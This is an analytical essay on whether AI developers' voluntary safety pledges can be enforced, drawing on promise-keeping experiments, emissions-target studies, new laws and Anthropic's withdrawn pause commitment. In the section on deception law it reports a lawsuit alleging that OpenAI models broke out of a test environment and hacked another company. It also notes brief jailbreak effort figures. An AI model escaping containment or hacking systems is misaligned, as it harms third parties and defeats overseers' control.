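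*Promise-Keeping and the Internal Judge* (Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval, 2026) examines how people lie under oath. An adviser saw three cards, each either starred or blank, and told an investor how many had stars. A card drawn at random then decided whether the investment succeeded. Advisers earned much more if the investor put money in, so they had reason to exaggerate. A blank card could expose an adviser who had one star and claimed three, but an adviser who claimed two could blame bad luck.

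In one experiment, advisers who took no oath misreported 90 per cent of the time. Swearing to tell the truth made advisers much more honest, and those who still lied avoided lies that the draw could expose. They did so even when the investor didn't know about the oath and the experimenters couldn't trace a breach to anyone. Advisers without an oath ran the same risk of exposure, so ordinary caution doesn't explain the difference. Kingsuwankul and colleagues conclude that people under oath answer to an "internal judge".

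Someone who acts as his own audience meets some conditions for enforcing a commitment that voters find difficult, because he always knows about the breach and doesn't need to coordinate with anyone. But he can also persuade himself that the breach was excusable. *Incomplete Promises and the Norm of Keeping Promises* notes that promises rarely cover every contingency, which leaves room for self-serving interpretations when circumstances change.

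### How large the inner cost is

The experiments show that c can be above zero without an outside audience, but only for small values of g. In *Most People Keep Their Word Rather Than Their Money*, Woike and Kanngiesser (2019) gave online workers extra money if they promised to return part of it later, and told them that nothing would happen if they broke the promise. *Promises on the go* describes a similar test outside the laboratory, where people promised to return at least half of €4.

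| Experiment | Gain from breaking the promise | Kept it | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woike and Kanngiesser | $0.10 | 98% | 24% of those who had not promised |
| Woike and Kanngiesser | $1 | 89% | 11% of those who had not promised |
| *Promises on the go* | at least €2 | 63% | 22% of those who had not promised |
| Charness and Dufwenberg | $4 | 79% | 33% of those who sent no promise |
| Vanberg | €4 | 73% | 54% with someone else's promise |
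| *Promises, image concerns, and excuses* | £4 | 76% | 21% of those who could not communicate |

When the cost of keeping a promise rose from ten cents to a dollar, the share of people who kept it fell by 9 percentage points. If the share fell by another 9 points with each further tenfold increase, about a third of people would keep a promise that cost them a million dollars. Nobody knows whether the pattern continues, and the experiments can't be used to predict whether people would keep promises worth billions.

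A promise can bind people even when others don't believe it. Woike and Kanngiesser asked other workers to guess what percentage of people had returned five cents as promised. The average guess was 58 per cent, but 95 per cent had returned the money.

An inner cost may also prevent large breaches but not small ones. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models someone who wants to appear better than he is and bears a higher cost for bigger lies. The cost could come from a dislike of lying, but also from the effort of falsifying records or the risk of an audit.

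Suppose an adviser gains 4 units of utility for each point he adds to a listener's estimate, and loses x² units, because he dislikes lying, when he exaggerates by x points. He exaggerates by 2 points, since a third would gain him 4 more units but lose him 5. A listener who knows this subtracts 2 points from whatever he reports. He then has to keep exaggerating, because she would subtract 2 points from an honest report too. If he disliked lying twice as much, he would still exaggerate by 1 point.

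When advisers report on a scale with a maximum, those near the top can't exaggerate enough to set themselves apart, so they make the same claims. Kartik finds that some advisers still do this however much lying harms them. His model covers reports rather than promises, but someone who feels worse about a large breach than a small one might likewise depart from a pledge a little at a time.

### Keeping a plan that no longer pays

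The philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen argued that it can be rational to keep to a plan even when breaking it would now be better and would bring no inner penalty. McClennen called this resolute choice. Someone who expects to give in to temptation may have to sacrifice something to remove the option of breaking the plan, whereas a resolute person can get the same result without that sacrifice.

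In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier proposed that it is rational to continue with a plan if one can still expect to do better than if one had never adopted it. Suppose Susan and Roberto would both slack without promises, but each will work if they expect the other to keep a promise to work. Susan's payoff is 8 if she breaks her promise, 7 if she keeps it, and 6 if neither of them promises. Gauthier thinks it rational for her to keep it, because she still does better than she would have without the promises.

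A failed threat does not pass this test. Once the neighbour has seized the province, fighting leaves the leader 80 worse off than if he had never threatened, so on Gauthier's account he should not fight. Resolute choice could therefore lead him to keep a promise of restraint that benefits both sides, but not to carry out the kind of threat that Fearon used audience costs to explain.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, published in 1983, tests the idea in an extreme case. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable scanner will read your intention, and if you qualify, the money will be in your account before it is time to drink. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money, but you may not arrange an outside reason to drink it, such as a side bet.

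By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. Since you know this tonight, it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to drink. Gauthier replies that a person who would drink gets the million and a day's illness, which is far better than nothing. He concludes that carrying out the plan is rational, because the plan is worth having only if you will carry it out.

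Critics answer that this shows only that you would benefit from being the kind of person who drinks. If a pill tonight would make you drink tomorrow, you should take the pill, but the drinking itself would still do you no good. The philosopher Michael Bratman adds that when tomorrow comes, you control only what happens from then on. He thinks it can be rational to resist a temptation you would later regret giving in to, but nobody would regret not drinking the toxin.

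The critics have the stronger argument about the toxin, because nothing that happened last night gives anyone a reason to make themselves ill today. Their case against Susan keeping her promise is less appealing, because two people who both accept it get 6 each instead of 7. But even if Gauthier is right that keeping the promise is rational, a partner still needs to know whether Susan will keep it.

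In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier accepted that resolute people need to be recognisable. Suppose half of all people are resolute and work only with partners they believe are resolute too. With the payoffs of the joint project, they do better than everyone else only if they recognise one another more than three times as often as they are fooled. This doesn't require anyone to punish them if they break a commitment.

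### What an organisation has instead of a conscience

A company feels no guilt, and the people who decide whether it keeps a pledge may not be the ones who made it. Vanberg's participants hardly responded to other people's promises. They rolled 54 per cent of the time for a new partner who had received someone else's promise, and 52 per cent for one who had received none. Di Bartolomeo and colleagues found a difference in one of their two conditions, 47 against 24 per cent, so an inherited promise may have some effect. Still, a new chief executive may feel much less bound by a pledge than the predecessor who made it.

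Routines can outlast the people who set them up. If a company's release procedure requires a safety test, a team that wants to skip the test has to get round the procedure first. The time and argument this takes will deter a busy team if skipping the test would save it less than that, but it won't deter managers who stand to gain much more. Routines are therefore better at preventing neglect than at preventing a deliberate breach.

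Staff who took the pledge seriously can feel an inner reluctance to break it, which the company itself lacks. An engineer who has told colleagues that she won't approve an untested product may refuse to do so because she gave her word. The form of the promise may also matter. Charness and Dufwenberg (2008), in *Broken Promises*, found that a preset promise, which players could only send or not send, worked little better than no message. But Woike and Kanngiesser found that clicking on a ready-made promise worked well, so standard wording can still be effective. In a large organisation, though, people have many excuses for breaking a pledge, since each member of a committee can attribute the decision to the others.

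Rules on who may change the pledge determine how many people must find a breach acceptable before it can happen. Suppose each of five directors has a 40 per cent chance of being willing to abandon the pledge, independently of the others. If one particular director can decide alone, the chance that the pledge is abandoned is 40 per cent. It is 32 per cent if a majority must agree, and 1 per cent if all five must. Real directors hear the same arguments and face the same pressures, so a unanimity rule protects a pledge less than these figures suggest. The rule also offers little protection if the company can easily rewrite it.

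Some commitments that seem to hold without a punishing audience have one inside the organization. If managers keep a pledge because staff would otherwise resign or talk to the press, the staff have to meet the same conditions as voters or a politburo. They have some advantages over voters, because they are closer to the decision and may be hard to replace.

When releasing a product would break a company's public commitment, an engineer whose approval is needed can refuse to take part. A procedure that delays the release also makes the commitment harder to break. Neither obstacle punishes anyone, and both would remain even if the managers knew that no employee would ever resign or complain.

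Managers who are determined to break the pledge can still remove many of the obstacles by rewriting the procedure and giving the engineer's job to someone who never promised anything. How easily they can do this often depends on whether colleagues, directors or outsiders would object in ways that could hurt them.

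## Who could punish a company for breaking a safety pledge

The largest American AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards that different dangerous capabilities require. In its framework, a company might promise not to release a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon until it has safeguards against that use. This is a promise of restraint, so the company will be tempted to break it for as long as it could sell the model.

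A safety pledge protects the public. A government that receives a promise from another government can watch for a breach and retaliate, but most people have never heard of the frameworks. Many of the people a dangerous model could harm aren't customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere.

The company also writes the pledge, interprets it and can usually revise it, whereas a leader who has threatened war over a province cannot easily revise the threat to exclude that province. The company can raise the level of danger at which it must provide a safeguard, or add an escape clause that states when it may stop keeping the pledge. Anyone who wants to punish the company must then show that the revision was itself a breach of faith.

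Competitors gain if the company keeps its word, and their gains can make the pledge harder to keep over time. Suppose releasing a model in breach of the pledge is worth 20 to the company while no competitor has a comparable model, but 80 once one does, because customers would otherwise leave. An expected penalty of 50 would deter the breach only until a competitor catches up. A competitor that loses customers because of the breach has a reason to complain, but one with a similar pledge may prefer to use the breach as an excuse to relax its own.

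### Five possible audiences

The table applies the six conditions for punishment to five groups that might enforce a pledge. The entries are judgements about the usual case.

| Condition | Customers | Investors | Employees | Journalists | Independent raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the pledge and the breach | Rarely: testing happens inside the company | Partly: they see what the company discloses | Often: some of them run the tests | Partly: they need leaks or admissions | Partly: they work mostly from public documents |
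| Disapproves of the breach | Some do, but many want the better product | Few do: restraint can cost them money | Many may: some took the job because of the pledge | Usually: a broken promise is a story | Yes: they exist to judge this |
| Can act together | Poorly: millions of users don't know one another | No need: each can sell alone | Yes: they share an employer and can talk | No need: one story is enough | No need: one report is enough |
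| Holds something the company values | Yes: revenue | Yes: capital | Yes: skills that are hard to replace | Only indirectly: they inform others | Only indirectly: others must act on the grade |
| Still wants to punish afterwards | Seldom: the new model is useful | Seldom: the release may raise profits | Uncertain: leaving costs them pay and influence | Briefly: the news moves on | Yes: the next edition is due anyway |
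| Can show outsiders that it would punish | Barely: few have left over a pledge | For poor profits, less so for safety | Partly: through open letters and resignations | Yes: they publish under their names | Yes for a bad grade, no for its effects |

Customers and investors control the most money but have the weakest motive to punish a company for breaking a safety pledge. Journalists and raters mainly make it more likely that someone else learns of the breach, because they have the motive to punish the company but no direct power over it.

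Employees come closest to meeting all six conditions. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was reinstated within five days. The staff of an AI company can evidently act together and harm the company. But these employees acted to restore an executive, not to enforce a safety pledge, and many owned shares whose value was at stake.

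An employee can report a breach without colleagues joining in, though the report achieves little unless somebody acts on it. If 30 people know that a company skipped a promised test, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 79 per cent. If legal protection doubles each person's chance, the figure rises to 96 per cent. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, offers such protection. It bars developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against certain employees who disclose catastrophic risks, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

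### Restraint as a costly signal

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a CSET paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, considers how AI companies could make their intentions believable. Besides tying hands and sinking costs, it describes two kinds of signal. A company incurs installment costs over time, for example by submitting to continuing verification. It incurs reducible costs up front but may later recover them, as with an investment in models that are easier to interpret. Installment costs seem particularly suited to a promise of restraint, because outsiders can notice if the company stops incurring them.

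The three authors compared OpenAI and Anthropic. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a system card, a document on the model's risks and what the company had done about them. The authors thought the card largely failed to signal concern for safety, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it by setting off a rush among competitors. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similarly capable product, which the authors read as a costly signal of restraint. However, the delay was a sunk cost, so it did not bind Anthropic later.

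Toner was then on OpenAI's board. According to the *New York Times*, Altman complained to her that the paper criticised OpenAI's approach and praised Anthropic's. He told colleagues that criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight, and that the paper was dangerous while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, was investigating the company. Toner defended it as academic work. Altman was concerned more with the harm the paper might do than with whether its argument was right, which suggests that the head of an AI company can worry a good deal about an informed critic when a regulator might take notice.

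### What happened when emissions targets expired

AI safety pledges are too few and too recent to study statistically. Corporate emissions targets are a useful comparison, because a company sets the target itself, gives something up to meet it, and by meeting it mostly benefits people who aren't its customers. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 firms whose targets ended in 2020, using the firms' own reports to CDP, an organisation that collects climate disclosures.

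| Outcome | Firms | Announced the outcome in a press release | Outcome appeared in the media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 (61%) | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | 88 (8%) | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 (31%) | 0 | 0 |

A target "disappeared" if the firm stopped reporting on it before its end date without meeting it, but still reported to CDP on other matters. Some of these firms had replaced the target with a more ambitious one for a later year. But among those whose emissions could be checked against an absolute target, 63 per cent would have missed it.

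Missing a target had no statistically significant effect on share prices, trading volume, shareholder proposals, media sentiment or environmental ratings, although announcing one had improved media sentiment and ratings. A firm could therefore benefit from setting a target and then miss it without a measurable penalty. Jiang and colleagues found that firms setting targets in later years tended to have worse environmental records, which would make sense if those firms had noticed the lack of penalties.

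The only penalty Jiang and colleagues found was a lower score from one ratings agency for firms that had missed unambitious emissions targets. They tested whether people had forgiven the failures because of the pandemic or had already reacted to earlier reports that a firm was behind. They also tested whether the missed targets had been unusually ambitious or emissions were unimportant in the industry. None of these explained the lack of other penalties.

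The simplest explanation is that hardly anyone knew about the failures. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 firms that failed, and only 26 of those reports admitted the failure. The media covered only three of the firms, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, and all three had admitted their failures themselves.

Exposure may have hurt Kraft Heinz and FedEx. After headlines about their missed targets, Kraft Heinz's shares fell by 5.8 per cent and FedEx's by 4.2 per cent, adjusted for the wider market, and both firms faced environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two cases prove little, but if a publicised failure does cost a firm 5 per cent of its value, and the media report three failures in 88, the expected cost of a failure is only 0.17 per cent. For a firm worth $100 billion, that is $170 million, compared with $5 billion if exposure were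 certain.

Requiring more disclosure doesn't necessarily solve this. In countries with mandatory environmental disclosure, 57 per cent of firms achieved their targets, compared with 71 per cent elsewhere, and the difference came mainly from targets that disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that firms under more pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it. They also acknowledge that reports of success may be less reliable in countries without such rules.

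Investors may even dislike a credible promise of restraint. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements*, examined 2,417 announcements and found that share prices tended to fall. Prices fell further when the firm's disclosures were more credible, and the firms whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more. (Their study of the 2020 targets had found no significant effect on prices, but it could test only 90 firms.) Shareholders who valued a company less because they expected it to keep a costly promise are unlikely to punish it for breaking that promise.

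AI companies probably get away with fewer broken pledges than the average firm in these studies, because there are only a few leading developers, and specialist reporters and campaigners read each new framework closely. But these observers may still be unable to prove a breach. An emissions target has a number and a date, whereas a safety framework often depends on the company's own judgement of how dangerous a model is.

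### Scoring AI companies on their promises

In 2023, 15 companies gave the White House eight voluntary commitments on AI, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and would let a thief run it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Two of the researchers independently answered every question for every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their co-authors.

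The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, with 92 per cent, partly because companies that made neither passed automatically.

A company with a low score may still have kept its pledge. Except on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence, and a company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements private. A high score doesn't prove that the pledge had any effect, since the company might have done the same things without it.

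Some of the promises were also so vague that it was hard to tell whether a company had broken them. For example, the companies had promised to protect children. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for working with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. They recommend that future commitments state what would count as fulfilling them, and that companies report publicly on their progress, perhaps six months later.

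This kind of scoring does correct one problem with the emissions targets, which was that a firm could usually stop mentioning its target without anyone noticing. A company that publishes nothing about its White House commitments gets a zero.

An audience can also lose interest or leave office. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, the government was no longer going to ask the 16 companies about the promises it had collected under Joe Biden. A reporter asked them all whether they would stand by those promises. Only some explicitly said yes, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Wang and colleagues had given both companies high scores, so silence need not mean that a company has stopped complying.

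The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) looked for weakened pledges as well as missing evidence. Seven outside experts, including Robert Trager, whose experiments on empty threats appear above, graded nine companies on 37 indicators. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a stated danger level. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did.

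Anthropic nevertheless ranked first, with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. A ranking is a poor way to punish companies that retreat from their pledges together, because none falls behind the others. Absolute grades can show a shared retreat, and no company received better than a B− for its safety framework. But the index does not measure whether a low grade makes a company lose customers or staff.

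A company can also challenge the rater. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral, a French developer that received a failing grade, objected that the index penalises companies that let customers control their models. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said the index was already affecting discussions inside companies. Tegmark is not a neutral source, but five of the nine companies did answer the institute's questionnaire.

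Raters could do more with access to a company's records. In September 2026 California passed two laws on who may audit AI systems and how auditors must stay independent. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that the laws don't require developers to have an audit, though having one can reduce their legal liability. A company with something to hide can therefore decline to be audited.

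### Where the law supplies a punisher

A regulator can punish a company without being angry about the breach or waiting for others to join in, and it can demand documents that a journalist would never see. But it can act only if breaking the pledge counts as something the law forbids.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Penalty | Does rewriting the pledge first help the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
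| Federal ban on deceptive practices | In force; the FTC is investigating AI companies | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it | Yes, for conduct after an open change |
| California's unfair competition and nuisance laws | In force; the state is suing OpenAI | The state wants changed practices and surrendered profits | Partly: a nuisance claim needs no promise |
| Securities fraud law | In force | Damages to investors, and fines | Yes, if investors learn of the change |
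| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation | Yes, if the company publishes the change in time |
| EU AI Act | In force; fines for model developers possible since August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | Only partly: the Act has its own safety duties |
| White House Accord | Signed in September 2026; auditors due by 31 December | None | There is no penalty to escape |

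### Deceiving the public and investors

Deception law punishes a company for misleading people about what it does. It clearly covers a company that advertises a safety test while secretly skipping it. A company that announces it will no longer run the test has broken its word but may not have deceived anybody, unless it never meant to keep the promise.

The FTC accused Facebook of deceiving users about their privacy, and in 2012 the company accepted an order that bound it to specific practices. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order. The fine came only with the second breach, after the FTC had replaced Facebook's own promises with terms it could enforce.

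The FTC is investigating AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, for possible unfair or deceptive acts (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over incidents that included its models breaking out of a test environment in July and hacking another AI company, Hugging Face. Bonta calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

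The complaint also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, meaning that it endangered the community. If a court accepts that argument, the company could be liable even if it had promised nothing, and rewriting its framework would be no defence. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has yet tested the allegations. Even the state has difficulty detecting broken pledges. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

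US securities law forbids a company to mislead investors about something that matters to its value, whether or not its shares trade on an exchange. The rule is much easier to enforce against a listed company, because the company has to file regular reports on its business and risks, thousands of shareholders can sue together, and they can use the daily share price to measure what they lost.

To recover money under securities law, shareholders must have lost something. If the share price doesn't move when a broken safety pledge comes to light, as it didn't for most missed emissions targets, they have little to claim. They may have no complaint at all about a breach that endangers outsiders and raises profits. Securities law can therefore strengthen investors' response to a breach only when they are already unhappy about it.

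Courts also tend to treat a general assurance, such as "safety is our priority", as too vague to mislead an investor. A company's lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer vague pledges and to warn in its filings that policies may change. Political leaders protect themselves in much the same way when they threaten "grave consequences" without naming them.

### Enforcing the framework itself

SB 53 comes closest to making a company keep its own pledge. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The attorney general can sue a company that fails to follow its framework or makes materially false statements about compliance.

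The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI broke the law at least three times in 2026, partly by releasing models without the risk ratings its own framework calls for. OpenAI denies this. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026) quotes the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, as saying that companies are free to set their own rules but must then follow them.

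The law's main weakness as a way of enforcing pledges is that a company can lower its standards as long as it reports major changes within 30 days, a rule described in Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A company could drop an emissions target without anyone noticing, but it must publish a weakened framework and give its reasons. This makes a retreat easier to see, but the law leaves the punishment to others.

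The fines are also small. The maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. If releasing a model a month early is worth $50 million, the state would need to prove 50 violations, each at the maximum fine, before the penalty matched the gain. A court case could hurt the company in other ways, such as by exposing internal documents.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, whatever they have pledged in their own safety frameworks. A company that signs the accompanying code of practice must also write a framework and send the European Commission any updates. If it deletes a safeguard from the framework, it must still meet the Act's requirements, although it can argue that another measure is enough. The Commission could fine a developer with $10 billion in turnover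 up to $300 million, and can also order it to restrict or withdraw a model. In many cases, the penalty could exceed the gain from releasing a model early, provided the Commission detects the breach and is willing to act.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of the results.

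Trump called the Accord morally binding. Its signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies says a government lawyer would strike both words from an enforceable agreement. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a firmer line, that the companies "are committed to doing this" with or without a legal requirement, but that wording carries no penalty either.

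In December the White House announced deadlines for the companies. They agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January.

A deadline makes a breach easier to recognise, because by 1 January a company will either have an auditor or not. But it doesn't specify how much the auditor may see or what happens after a bad report. Deception law might help a little, since a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor would risk an FTC case. A company that openly missed the deadline would probably risk only embarrassment.

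The Trump administration has also tried to override state AI laws, which could remove one of the few existing ways to punish a company for breaking a safety pledge. By late November 2026 it had used an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) explains. A bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, now wants it to leave stronger state laws in place.

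Voters may have some influence over which version passes. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Few of those voters could say which company had changed which pledge, but they don't need to know if they elect people who will have a regulator find out. The new Congress has yet to show whether it will do that.

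## Three AI company pledges tested in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide whether to keep commitments that had become hard to keep. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. In the same week, it refused to drop two limits on military use of its models, although the Pentagon was threatening to punish it. In August, OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that a new model might have crossed the highest danger threshold in its safety framework.

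### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The policy listed levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic promised to pause development and release if a model was going to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready. A later version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still described this as a public commitment not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless Anthropic's safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

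The promise always had an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes how it changed.

| Version | Promise to pause | What Anthropic allowed itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Yes | To loosen its safeguards in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Yes | To loosen them if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
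| 3.0 (February 2026) | No | To adopt the strictest safeguards only if other developers do, or if it has a clear lead |

The 2024 clause would probably have released a company from its promise when a less careful competitor was about to overtake it, which is also when the company would lose a great deal by pausing. A company with no close competitor couldn't have used the clause, but it would have lost little by waiting.

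In version 3.0, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but moved more demanding ones, such as security strong enough to stop hostile states from stealing a model, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish a report on the risks from its models every three to six months, along with a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since then without restoring the promise. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company says of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen, which means Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had required a pause.

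### The case for dropping the promise

The fullest defence of the change is Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, led the rewriting, and in 2023 he had helped METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, develop the idea of such policies. He says that a voluntary pause was never a main goal, and that the policy was supposed to make a company work urgently on safeguards because missing a standard it had publicly associated with safety would be embarrassing. This requires people whose opinion the company cares about, but they don't need the power to stop the company.

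His best example concerns jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to help with something it should refuse, such as making a biological weapon. To prevent them, researchers had to develop filters, and engineers had to run the filters on live products without making the products too slow or expensive. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked. Many of these people had other priorities. But everyone knew Anthropic had publicly committed to the goal, so anyone who endangered it met resistance. When someone proposed changing a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next public report.

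Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved this level of protection without something very like the RSP. This is an insider's judgement, and he is unsure whether the goal deserved so much effort. Commenters on his post disagreed about how good the protection was. One thought a determined person could get a model to answer a particular forbidden question in about ten hours. Another, who had helped break the biological filters, said it had taken more like 40 hours, and that Anthropic had then fixed the flaw.

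Karnofsky thinks a public goal motivates people only if they believe they can reach it. People generally understood the next level of safeguards to mean protecting models from theft by state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of needing those safeguards within two years. He saw no plausible way to be ready in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. The urgency of the earlier work disappeared, and staff seemed to be choosing between long shots that would probably waste resources and gradual improvements they would have made anyway.

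Karnofsky also argues that pausing alone would achieve little. Some companies not far behind would see a pause as an opportunity, and it would probably help them raise money and recruit staff. A pause might not alarm governments either, because a company can be unable to show that a model is safe long before it can show that the model is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed a low risk of helping to produce certain weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that a company that paused on the basis of such evidence would look deluded.

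He accepts that Anthropic might one day be right to pause alone. But he doubts that anyone can specify the circumstances in advance, so he doesn't want the company to be committed to it.

### How a strict pledge can discourage honesty

Karnofsky also thinks the promise made it harder for Anthropic to assess its own models. If the company declared that a model had crossed the next threshold, it would have to pause or slow down. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgements, but he worried about its possible effects as models improved.

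A company that has pledged to pause is under pressure to deny that its model is dangerous, because it decides for itself whether the condition for pausing has been met. Suppose the tests of a new model are ambiguous, but the staff privately think it has crossed the threshold. The company would lose 80 by pausing. If it denies the danger and outsiders later prove it wrong, it loses 150, but the evidence is so unclear that the chance of this is only 20 per cent. The expected loss from denial is therefore 30, and a company that cared only about these losses would choose denial. If it only had to publish an embarrassing report after admitting the danger, and lost 10 by doing so, it would tell the truth.

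A heavier penalty for releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would work only if outsiders could show that the company's assessment of the model was wrong. The company never admits to having a dangerous model, so it never formally breaks its pledge.

Outsiders also learn less from what the company tells them. Suppose three in ten models cross the threshold, and the company never raises a false alarm. If it admits the danger for nine in ten of those models, a model it calls safe has about a 4 per cent chance of being over the threshold. If the threat of a pause leads it to do so for only three in ten, that chance rises to 23 per cent.

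A company could also relieve the pressure without dropping its promise, by letting outsiders decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic says it wants external reviewers but has promised to use them only in limited circumstances. Karnofsky explains that impartial reviewers are hard to find, partly because Anthropic's employees have many friends in the field and could be major donors to the nonprofits that might do the work. Williams and Freund object that, in the meantime, the company is judging itself.

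They do accept that the old policy gave Anthropic bad incentives, and point out that its escape clause would have added another. Anthropic would have had a reason to argue that its model added little to the danger from competitors' models, even if it added a lot, so that it could use the clause. The new policy removes the automatic pause but probably not all of the pressure, since a company that reports a serious danger may still alarm customers and regulators.

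### Broken trust and its price

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected in a comment on Karnofsky's post that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. He said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He compared Anthropic to a website that promises never to share users' private messages, then shares them after using a clause that lets it change its privacy policy.

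Habryka had quoted earlier remarks by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher. Hubinger replied that he had only been explaining what the policy said, and that its text had clearly stated when Anthropic would pause. He may be right about the text, but people who wanted to know what Anthropic would do also needed to know how easily it could change the text.

Karnofsky says the change wasn't easy and took a year of effort after he first pushed for it in February 2025. This suggests that a public pledge creates some internal resistance to breaking it, even when the company has reserved the right to revise it. Here, though, the resistance only delayed the change.

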